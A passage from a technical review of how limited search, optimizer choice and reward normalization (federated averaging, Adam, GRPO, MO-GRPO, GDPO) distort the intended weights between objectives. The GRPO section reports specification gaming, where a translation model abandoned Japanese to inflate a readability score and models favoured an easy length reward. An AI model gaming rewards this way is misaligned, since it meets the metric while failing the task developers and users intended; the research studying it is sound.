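Average speed was slightly higher at 30 and 50 iterations, which Peridis and colleagues attribute to reckless decisions by planners that had not searched enough. Using so few iterations therefore shifted the balance from safety towards speed, although the weights stayed the same. This probably happened because each vehicle has 15 possible actions, so 30 iterations allow an average of only two simulations per action. Two simulations are almost always enough to show an action's effect on speed, but they can miss a collision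 that occurs in only some continuations.

The experiment does not show how large the change in effective weights was. To measure it, the researchers would have had to find the weights with which a thorough search produces the same driving as the limited one. More search also did not always trade speed for safety, since speed was still rising slightly at 1,000 iterations, long after collisions had stopped.

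A neural network that guided the search eliminated collisions at all three traffic levels by 200 iterations. But at 30 and 50 iterations, the guided planner usually had more collisions than the unguided one. Peridis and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the network on searches of 1,000 iterations.

Language model agents also have limited search budgets, but no experiment appears to have isolated how the budget affects the balance between goals. *Failing to Explore* (2026) finds that models commit too early to one line of search and end up with lower rewards. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) studies how agents should divide a limited number of tool calls and output tokens when answering questions. These experiments measure success at a single task, so they cannot show which of two goals would suffer more from a smaller budget. A suitable test would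 score two goals separately and vary only the budget.

### Planning for one agent at a time

Planning jointly for many robots is hard because their choices multiply. If each of ten robots can move in four directions or wait, there are almost 10 million combinations at every step. Prioritized planning, which *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) traces to work by Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez in 1987, avoids this by planning for each robot in turn:

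1. Rank the robots.
2. Find the best route for the first robot, ignoring the others.
3. Find the best route for the next robot that avoids the routes already planned.
4. Repeat for the remaining robots. A robot with no available route stays where it is until a later round of planning.

Suppose only one of two robots can use a narrow passage. Robot 1 needs 10 steps with the passage and 11 without it. Robot 2 needs 10 with it and 20 without. The objective is to minimize total steps, counting both robots equally. If the planner plans for robot 1 first, robot 1 gets the passage and the total is 10 + 20 = 30. If it plans for robot 2 first, the total is 11 + 10 = 21. The first order saves robot 1 one step but adds ten steps to robot 2's route, which makes sense only if robot 1's time counts more than ten times as much.

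The ranking determines whether the same robot always benefits. *Route Fragmentation Based on Resource-centric Prioritisation for Efficient Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) considers ranking farm robots by name, by shortest route or by time since they started their current task. Ranking by name gives the same robots priority every time, but the order can change when they are ranked by time.

Few studies have measured fairness in drone airspace, according to the research organization CNA (2023). One of them, *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM* by Evans, Egorov and Munn, simulates two operators whose flights share airspace. Whoever files a flight plan first keeps it, and a flight filed later that conflicts with it has to delay its departure. One operator files up to 30 minutes ahead, and the other files only when it wants to leave.

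When both operators filed at departure time, their average delays were similar. The table shows the average delays when one operator filed 30 minutes ahead and each made 250 requests an hour.

| Service | Early filer's delay | Late filer's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | Just over 30 minutes | More than 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Air taxis | About 1 minute | More than 20 minutes |

With 25 requests an hour per operator, the two operators' delays differed by less than ten seconds. At low and moderate traffic, an operator that filed early enough was delayed little more than it would have been with no competitor, so the late filer bore nearly all the delay caused by sharing the airspace.

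The choice of fairness measure affects the comparison between light and heavy traffic. Evans and colleagues used a score that equals 1 when both operators bear the same cost. When cost was proportional to delay, the score was 0.35 in light traffic and 0.85 in heavy traffic, even though the delays in light traffic lasted only seconds. When long delays counted more than proportionally, heavy traffic scored lower.

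Whether the unfairness comes from the specification or the optimizer could also be disputed. Aviation has long accepted first come, first served as a rule for sharing resources. If the operators have agreed that the rule is fair, it is part of the specification, and the late filer's delay follows from it. If the system uses filing order only because it makes planning easier, the delay is a side effect of the optimizer. Evans and colleagues suggest limiting how far in advance an operator can gain priority by filing.

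A planner can also try several orders and keep the best plan. In the two-robot example, trying both orders finds the plan with a total of 21. Choosing the order at random would give each robot an equal chance of going first, but the average total would be 25.5. Ten robots can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so a planner could normally try only a small sample.

*Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026) instead searches for joint plans that pass several fairness tests, then chooses the one with the highest total welfare. An agent's welfare is the value of reaching its destination minus the cost of the trip. One test requires that no two agents' welfare differ by more than a set amount. This can reject a plan that gives every agent its best route, because some agents have further to travel. The method therefore changes the specification as well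 as the search. The paper does not compare the method with prioritized planning, so its results do not show how much unfairness comes from the planning order.

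## Training that stops before every term is learned

Model training has a search budget too, usually a limited number of steps. When the steps run out, a model may have learned some terms of its objective almost perfectly and others hardly at all. More training often closes this gap, but some training methods converge to the wrong balance between terms however long they run.

### Fast and slow terms

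Developers train most models with some form of gradient descent. At each step, it calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter downhill by its slope times a step size, also called the learning rate. Suppose a loss has two terms of equal weight, and each depends on its own parameter. If x and y are the parameters' distances from their best values, the loss is

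½x² + ½ × 0.01y²

The slopes are x and 0.01y, so the curvature, or the rate at which the slope changes, is 1 for the first term and 0.01 for the second. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and y by 1 − 0.005 = 0.995. After ten steps, training has removed 99.9 percent of the first error (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 remains) but only 5 percent of the second (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951 remains), although the exact optimum has no error in either.

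Training for more steps fixes this. At a step size of 0.5, the second error falls to 0.1 percent of its starting value after about 1,400 steps. A larger step size cannot fix it, because the second error shrinks by less than 2 percent per step when the step size is below 2, and the first error grows with every step when it is above 2.

The model trained for only ten steps has no effective weights, because another model would be better on both terms. The best model is the same for any positive weights, but the weights still affect how fast each error falls, because gradient descent multiplies each term's slope by its weight. If the second term had a weight of 100, both errors would halve at every step. A developer who raises the weight of a neglected goal may therefore get a better model even though the original weights were right.

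### Federated averaging

Longer training works in this example because the two terms don't compete. When terms share parameters, unequal progress can shift the result permanently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved this for federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones. The standard method, federated averaging, repeats three steps:

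1. A server sends the current model to the devices, known as clients.
2. Each client takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data.
3. The server averages the clients' changes and applies the average to the shared model.

The stated objective is a weighted sum of the clients' losses:

F(x) = p₁F₁(x) + p₂F₂(x) + … + pₘFₘ(x)

Here x stands for the model's parameters, and pᵢ is client i's weight, normally its share of the data. Suppose client i takes τᵢ steps per round at learning rate η. If η is small, the client's gradient ∇Fᵢ(x) hardly changes during the round, so its steps together change the model by about −ητᵢ∇Fᵢ(x). The server's average change is then

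−η × (p₁τ₁∇F₁(x) + p₂τ₂∇F₂(x) + … + pₘτₘ∇Fₘ(x))

This is a gradient step on a surrogate objective, in which client i's weight is

wᵢ = pᵢτᵢ / (p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + … + pₘτₘ)

The method therefore multiplies each client's weight by its number of steps and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two clients each have a weight of 0.5 and take 90 and 10 steps, their weights become 45/50 = 0.9 and 5/50 = 0.1.

Suppose the model is a single number x, the first client's loss is ½x² and the second's is ½(x − 10)². Under the stated weights, the best value is 5, where each client has a loss of 12.5. Federated averaging settles near 1, where the first client's loss is about 0.5 and the second's is about 40.5. More rounds of training bring the model closer to this value, not to 5.

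Clients often take different numbers of steps. If the server gives every client the same amount of time, faster devices complete more steps. If every client makes the same number of passes over its data, clients with more data take more steps, so the amount of data affects both the stated weight and the number of steps. For example, if one of two clients has nine times as much data as the other, its stated weight is 0.9. It also takes nine times as many steps, which raises its effective weight to 81/82, or about 0.99.

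For a broad class of losses, Wang and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the true objective falls to within a limit proportional to χ²κ², where κ² measures how much the clients' gradients differ and

χ² = (p₁ − w₁)²/w₁ + … + (pₘ − wₘ)²/wₘ

The limit is zero if all clients take the same number of steps in the same way, or if they all have the same loss. Otherwise it does not shrink with more rounds, and in one constructed example the error stays that large.

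The error also persisted in a simulation of 30 clients that took between 1 and 96 steps per round, even when each client's number of steps changed randomly from round to round. It is systematic when some clients are always faster, but arbitrary when the number of steps varies randomly, because then no client has an advantage on average.

### The FedNova correction

The server could require the same number of steps from every client, but fast clients would then have to wait for slow ones. An earlier method, FedProx, adds a penalty that grows as a client's model moves away from the server's. This brings the weights closer to the stated ones but slows training.

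Wang and colleagues propose FedNova, which divides each client's change by its number of steps before averaging. The server then multiplies the average by the mean number of steps, so that training doesn't slow down. In the two-client example the mean is 50, so the first client's change is multiplied by 50/90 and the second's by 50/10. The division cancels τᵢ in the formula for the weights, which leaves wᵢ = pᵢ.

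The proof assumes that each client's loss is smooth, that its gradient estimates are correct on average with limited noise, and that the clients' gradients differ by a limited amount. It also uses a learning rate that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. The learning rate matters because τᵢ cancels exactly only if a client's gradient is constant during the round.

In the two-client example, a client that takes τ steps with learning rate η covers a share 1 − (1 − η)^τ of the distance to its own best value. Replacing τ in the formula with this share gives the weights for any learning rate. The table shows these weights for the first and second client.

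| Learning rate | Federated averaging | FedNova |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.22 and 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the first client gets close to its own best value long before its 90th step, so its later steps add little. FedNova still divides that client's total update by 90, which overcorrects in favour of the second client. A lower learning rate brings FedNova close to the stated weights but moves federated averaging further from them.

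Wang and colleagues tested both methods on an image classifier, with the training photographs divided unevenly among 16 clients. Each client made two passes over its own data per round, which took between 16 and 408 steps. After 100 rounds, federated averaging reached 60.7 percent accuracy and FedNova 66.3 percent. When the clients used momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, the figures were 65.3 and 73.3 percent. Adding FedNova to SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects each client's gradients but doubles the communication, made no difference in a similar test. These figures come from one shared test set, so they don't show which clients gained.

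FedNova can only restore the weights stated in the objective. If those weights are shares of the data, clients with little data will still get little weight, and giving them more would require a different objective.

### Rare words

Terms also train at different speeds when some kinds of example are much rarer than others. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A few tokens are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the kth most common token is roughly proportional to 1/k.

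In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained the language model GPT2-Small on text from Wikipedia. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10 percent of the text. The objective counts every occurrence equally, so the groups had about the same total weight.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step. Adam does too, but it also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. In a comparison of the two optimizers, the model trained with SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. The model trained with Adam improved on every group.

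Kunstner and colleagues explain this with a version of the two-term example. Suppose each class has its own parameter and a curvature of 1, and class k makes up a share πₖ of the data. With step size α, the fraction of its error left after t steps is

(1 − απₖ)^t

Gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the most common class, so it learns rare classes slowly. In a simplified classifier, its loss on class k provably falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's share of the training data and t is training time, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels πₖ. Under sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each slope, the speed in the same classifier doesn't depend on class frequency.

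The same cancellation applies to weights that a developer sets on purpose. If one term has ten times the weight of another and the two terms depend on separate parameters, sign descent trains both at the same speed. A run that stops early may then give the more important term less priority than the developer intended.

Rare classes might also be harder to learn for some other reason, so the researchers built a dataset of handwritten digits to check. Half the images came from ten classes with about 5,000 examples each, and half from 10,240 classes with five examples each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. When the researchers trained on the rare classes alone, both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the imbalance caused the difficulty. The gap between the optimizers also appeared when every step used all the data,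 which rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause. But imbalance does not always slow gradient descent, which can learn each example separately at the same speed if the inputs have almost nothing in common.

When Kunstner and colleagues multiplied the training loss on each class by 1/√πₖ, SGD consistently did better on the original, unweighted objective. Multiplying by 1/πₖ, which would give every class the same total weight, did not always help. The weights that worked best in training therefore differed from those in the objective the researchers wanted to minimize.

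These experiments mostly measure how quickly a model fits its training data. Gradient descent fitted every class in a small test problem when given enough time. The same difference between common and rare tokens also appeared when GPT2-Small was tested on text outside its training data.

More recent work compares Adam with Muon, an optimizer that makes its updates to each matrix of parameters about equally large in every direction. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), models learned facts that appeared with very different frequencies. With Muon, accuracy on rare facts was already strong after 2,000 steps and close to its maximum after 5,000, while models trained with Adam still did worse on rare facts than on common ones. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) trained small models on children's stories and found that accuracy on new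 text rose faster with Muon for both rare and frequent tokens, so Muon's advantage may be partly a general gain in speed. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) links the advantage to imbalance by measuring the curvature along each optimizer's steps. In synthetic data, the difference in curvature between the two optimizers grew by a factor of 1.8 as token frequencies became more unequal. This measure does not show how well the models predicted rare tokens.

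### Groups of people

A small demographic group resembles a rare class, so the choice of optimizer might also affect fairness. In *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, Kolahdouzi and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each parameter. In their simple mathematical model of training on imbalanced groups, RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer, is more likely than SGD to reach a fair solution, especially when the imbalance is severe.

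In the paper's equations, both optimizers settle around the same biased point, but RMSProp varies more widely around it and so is more likely to end near the fair solution. If that variation is symmetric, RMSProp is also more likely to end further from the fair solution than the biased point is. The analysis therefore gives no reason to expect a fairer result from RMSProp on average.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested four optimizers on seven image datasets, using the same type of network throughout and tuning the settings for each dataset. The table shows the average gap in accuracy between groups, in percentage points. For the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, they measured how well the model ranked malignant cases above benign ones.

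| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 6.76 | 7.89 | 7.67 | 7.33 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 3.30 | 2.26 | 2.72 | 3.59 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity | Gender | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | 4.31 | 4.23 | 6.80 | 6.02 |
| HAM10000 | Malignancy | Age | 4.11 | 4.53 | 3.40 | 5.27 |
| Fitz17k | Malignancy | Skin type | 2.92 | 2.34 | 2.11 | 3.51 |
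| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 3.57 | 2.87 | 1.68 | 1.35 |

Each of the four optimizers had the smallest gap on at least one dataset. On CelebA, SGD had a smaller gap than the three adaptive optimizers, so adaptive optimizers are not always fairer.

Some of these differences are larger than expected from chance. On CelebA, the gap was 1.1 points smaller with SGD than with Adam, and the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.3 points. On HAM10000, the standard deviations were between 1.1 and 3.2 points, so the ranking of the optimizers could easily change in new runs. The HAM10000 ranking also depends on the measure. AdamW had the smallest gap, and SGD had the best result for the worse-off group. Adam came closest to equalized odds, which requires the same rates of correct and mistaken positive predictions in each group.

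Tan and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the number of examples in each step. They looked at five measures on each of the seven datasets, and in 23 of the 35 cases the choice of optimizer caused the most variation. They recommend testing several optimizers before spending effort on the other two settings.

Learning speed is only one possible explanation for the differences between groups. An optimizer may also lead to a solution that works better on new cases. *On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that models trained by SGD with larger learning rates and smaller samples rely less on misleading shortcuts, such as using the background to identify a bird. Faster learning can be harmful if a model memorizes the few examples it has from a small group.

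The comparisons also vary more than the optimizer. Tan and colleagues lowered the learning rate on a fixed schedule for SGD and ended training when the model's overall score stopped improving for ten passes through the data. That rule can end a run while the model's score on a small group is still improving. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that even retraining a model with a different random seed can greatly change its measured bias, largely because the seed changes the order of the training data.

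To tell slow learning from poor generalization, researchers could record each group's training loss and keep training until it levels off. If the difference between groups on new cases then disappeared, slow learning would be the likely cause. If the model fitted both groups' training data equally well but still did worse on new cases from one of them, more training would not help.

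## Reinforcement learning with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often combine several rewards, such as scores for correctness, length and safety, in a weighted sum. Some algorithms then rescale the scores, which changes how much each question counts and sometimes how much each reward counts.

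### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that dates from 2024, repeats four steps:

1. The model generates a group of answers to the same question.
2. Each answer receives a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
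4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model answers a question four times, and one answer is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct answer's advantage is 1.5 and each wrong answer's is −0.5. If all four answers were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect on the model.

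### Hard and easy questions

Suppose the stated objective is the average success rate over all questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the question contributes ∇p to the gradient. In a large group, subtracting the mean does not change this contribution on average, because the model cannot make all its answers more likely at once. But a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). After the division, the question contributes

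∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The table shows how much this multiplies the gradient.

| Success rate p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

A question that the model almost always gets wrong, or almost always gets right, therefore counts about five times as much as one it gets right half the time.

The surrogate objective is the function of p whose slope equals this multiplier. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that it is 2 arcsin √p. The slope of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), and the slope of √p is 1/(2√p), so the chain rule gives

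2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, and this can favour a different model than the average of p would. Suppose one change to the model would raise its success rate on a question from 0.50 to 0.54, and another would raise it on a different question from 0.01 to 0.03. The first adds twice as much to the stated objective, but in the surrogate objective the first adds 0.08 and the second adds 0.15.

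The reweighting is much weaker in small groups. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's general formula implies that a question with p = 0.01 counts only about 1.4 times as much as one with p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, all eight answers are wrong 92 percent of the time, in which case the question has no effect.

Other algorithms have different surrogate objectives. Training only on the correct answers leads to an objective close to log p, which multiplies the gradient by 1/p and so gives extra weight only to the hard questions. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, keeps the average success rate as its objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to p itself. They also point out that all these objectives would have the same optimum if a model could learn to answer every question correctly. The choice of objective matters when the model cannot do so,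 or when training stops before it has.

### Rewards with different spreads

With several rewards, developers usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a formula for how closely the advantage then follows each reward. If reward i has standard deviation σᵢ and the total has standard deviation σ, the correlation between reward i and the advantage in a large group is

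(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢσ)

where Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The proof is short. The advantage is just the total, shifted and rescaled, so its correlation with any reward is the same as the total's.

If the rewards are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. With two independent rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage depends mostly on the second reward. MO-GRPO instead standardizes each reward separately within the group before adding them up, which makes both correlations 0.71.

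The first experiment compared the methods on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of 50 actions. The three rewards had random noise with standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO improved all three. This shows that one noisy reward can prevent or slow learning from the others. The experiment did not involve conflicting goals, because the same action was best on average for every reward.

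In the translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o mini, which was not used in the training, compared the translations with those of the untrained model. The table shows the results for Llama, with the sum of the two rewards added.

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Share preferred to the untrained model's |
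|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

Llama trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it paraphrased the source in easier English, and the output scored 0.99 for readability and still 0.57 for accuracy. When the same model was trained with GRPO to translate into Chinese, 68.7 percent of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 percent before training and 5.6 percent with MO-GRPO.

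These failures seem to come from the reward rather than from GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues blame. The stated objective was the sum of the two rewards, and the table shows that GRPO achieved a higher sum than MO-GRPO, as it did in the other four combinations of model and language they tested. Text in the wrong language received high readability scores, so this was specification gaming, and GRPO exploited it further because it was the more successful optimizer. Changing the reward largely fixed the problem. When the researchers added a large penalty for text that was not in Chinese, only 1.2 percent of GRPO's outputs were in another language, and GPT-4o mini rated 71.5 percent of GRPO's translations above the untrained model's. MO-GRPO's advantage shrank to 2.5 points.

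### One divisor for all the rewards

The formula for the advantage also shows that the division is not what makes one reward dominate. With weights w₁ and w₂, rewards r₁ and r₂, and group means m₁ and m₂, the advantage is

(w₁(r₁ − m₁) + w₂(r₂ − m₂)) / σ

Dividing by σ scales both terms equally, so each reward keeps its stated weight among answers to the same question, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*. Ichihara and colleagues support this with a further theorem, which shows that the correlations are the same in Dr. GRPO, where nothing is divided.

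In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the dominant reward therefore gets its influence from the scale on which the developers entered it. A weight of 1 means little without the units. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if one measures each reward in standard deviations, GRPO multiplies its weight by σᵢ/σ. If one measures the rewards in points instead, the ratio between the weights is exactly what the developers specified. In the translation task, the exploitation of the readability score also disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by a fixed standard deviation estimated in advance. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters, rather than normalization within each group.

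The divisor does change the balance between questions, because each question has its own σ. Hu and colleagues kept the numerator but replaced the covariances in σ² with correlations, which do not depend on the scale of the rewards. They used this method to train a coding model with 7 billion parameters on seven rewards, including rewards for running without errors, passing tests and speed. The model solved 24.1 percent of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8 percent for GRPO. Their method also changes the overall size of the training steps, so the gain may not come entirely from the new balance between questions.

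### Different results, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect of the division. Suppose a model gives two answers to each question, and each answer receives two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages of the worse and the better answer. Like MO-GRPO, GDPO normalizes each reward separately and adds the results. It also rescales all the advantages in a training batch by a common factor, which the table omits.

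| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

When GRPO compares two answers, the better one gets the same advantage whether it scores higher on both rewards or on only one. This departs from the stated objective, which counts an improvement on both rewards twice as much as an improvement on one.

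GRPO also gives the same advantage to any two answers to the same question that have the same total reward. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to describe images, proves this for continuous rewards and treats it as a defect, but a weighted sum implies that answers with equal totals are equally good. If correctness and format have equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format is worth as much as a wrong answer in the right format.

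Separate normalization breaks such ties in a way the developers did not specify. Suppose that one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. The first three have the same total reward. Separate normalization gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.63 and each well-formatted answer 0.37, because correctness was rarer than good formatting in this group. If correctness had been more common, the well-formatted answers would have had the larger advantage.

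### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must request the right function with the right inputs. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for format was either 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the required format. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
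|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The model trained without the division never produced the correct format. The stated weights do not explain this, because the other two methods did better on both measures. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable. The difference in scale between the rewards may also have contributed. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so without the division, questions whose answers differ in correctness produce much larger updates than questions whose answers differ only in format. The 100 training steps may have been too few for the model to learn the format.

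GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, GDPO's average over four benchmarks was 1.6 points higher than GRPO's for the largest model, but within 0.2 points of it for the three smaller ones.

### A weight that barely mattered

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on competition mathematics. An answer earned one point if it was correct and another if it was no longer than 4,000 tokens. When they trained a smaller version of the model with GRPO and GDPO, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, and correctness fell at first.

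The researchers then tried to make length matter less in training by reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the share of answers over the limit changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. The share clearly increased only when the weight on length was reduced to 0.25.

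Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximize the easier reward first, whatever its weight. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards adds to the problem. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. The length weight then multiplies both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels out. Such a question pushes the model towards short answers just as strongly at a weight of 0.25 as at 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GDPO responded almost as little to the weight, which does not cancel in the same way there.

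The stated weights may account for much of the result. On AIME, training with GRPO at equal weights reduced accuracy from 55.4 to 50.2 percent but cut the share of answers over the limit from 85.6 to 2.1 percent. Losing 5.2 points on accuracy to gain 83.5 on length is worthwhile at any length weight above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06, and every weight in the test was higher. The developers may have meant a weight of 0.5 to strongly favour correctness, but on these figures it still favours the short answers.

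### Conditioned rewards

Reducing the weight also leaves the model with a reward for short wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed that reward by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the total reward for each kind of answer at equal weights.

| Length reward | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
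| Conditioned | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rewards, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. Under the conditioned reward, it gets nothing, and a question on which every answer is wrong no longer contributes to the model's updates. With this change, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, as intended. The results on AIME at equal weights were as follows.

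| Method | Length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Original | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Original | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditioned reward corrects the specification, because no weighting of the original two rewards is equivalent to it. The choice of algorithm still matters. With the same conditioned reward, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO and exceeded the length limit less often on all five mathematics benchmarks, so the difference does not come from how the two methods trade accuracy against length.

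Ye and colleagues use a similar condition for image captions. Their model receives a reward for good language only if the caption's length is within a set range of a reference caption's. This avoids pushing the model towards the reference length too early in training.

### Priorities expressed through scale

Separate normalization divides each reward by its standard deviation in the group, σᵢ, so a reward with a stated weight of wᵢ gets an effective weight proportional to wᵢ/σᵢ. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct, which gives the correctness reward a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the answers score 0.90 for politeness and half score 0.91, which gives that reward a standard deviation of 0.005. If the stated weights are equal, a difference of 0.01 in politeness then counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, because normalization has multiplied the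 relative weight on politeness by 100.

This may be what a developer wants if the scales of the rewards are accidental. Ichihara and colleagues present the method as a way to use existing scoring models without tuning their scales. They acknowledge that equal treatment can be wrong when the goals differ in priority, as safety and style do, and suggest adding weights to the normalized rewards. Girgis and colleagues also normalize separately, and note that doing so does not exactly preserve the original objective. Their algorithm adjusts the weights during training until the model meets set limits on unwanted behaviour, and they found that the model met those limits more reliably with separate normalization.

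Treating every reward equally can also prevent progress. Ichihara and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions, with one reward for quality and another for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left them at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. The researchers regard this as the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but developers who care more about quality might disagree.

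The scale of a reward can also reflect a priority that the developers intended. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for self-driving cars. Their reward is the sum of terms for comfort, speed limits and progress, but it is set to zero if the car collides or leaves the road. Here, each answer is a possible trajectory, and a group contains several trajectories for the same traffic scene.

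Tang and colleagues object to dividing by each group's standard deviation, even with a single combined reward. Suppose that in one scene half the trajectories collide and score 0, while the rest score 10. In another scene all the trajectories are safe, but small differences in comfort give half of them 9 and half 10. GRPO gives the better trajectories an advantage of 1 and the worse ones −1 in both scenes, although the gap in score is ten times as large in the first. Nearly 80 percent of the groups in their data contained no safety violations, so most of the training signal came from comfort and the other minor terms.

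The alternative subtracts the group's mean but divides by the same constant for every group. The table compares the two methods on the nuPlan driving benchmark, where higher scores are better.

| Training | Collision avoidance | Speed limits | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 94.83 | 96.57 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| With GRPO | 93.87 | 99.65 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
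| With a fixed constant | 97.32 | 99.45 | 91.94 | 91.23 |

GRPO made the planner faster and better at following traffic laws but slightly more likely to collide. Using the fixed constant improved collision avoidance but lost most of the gain in progress. Both runs used the same reward, so the optimizer clearly shifted the balance between goals. The conditioned reward did not prevent this. A collision cancelled all of a trajectory's reward, but that only affects comparisons with other trajectories in the same scene.

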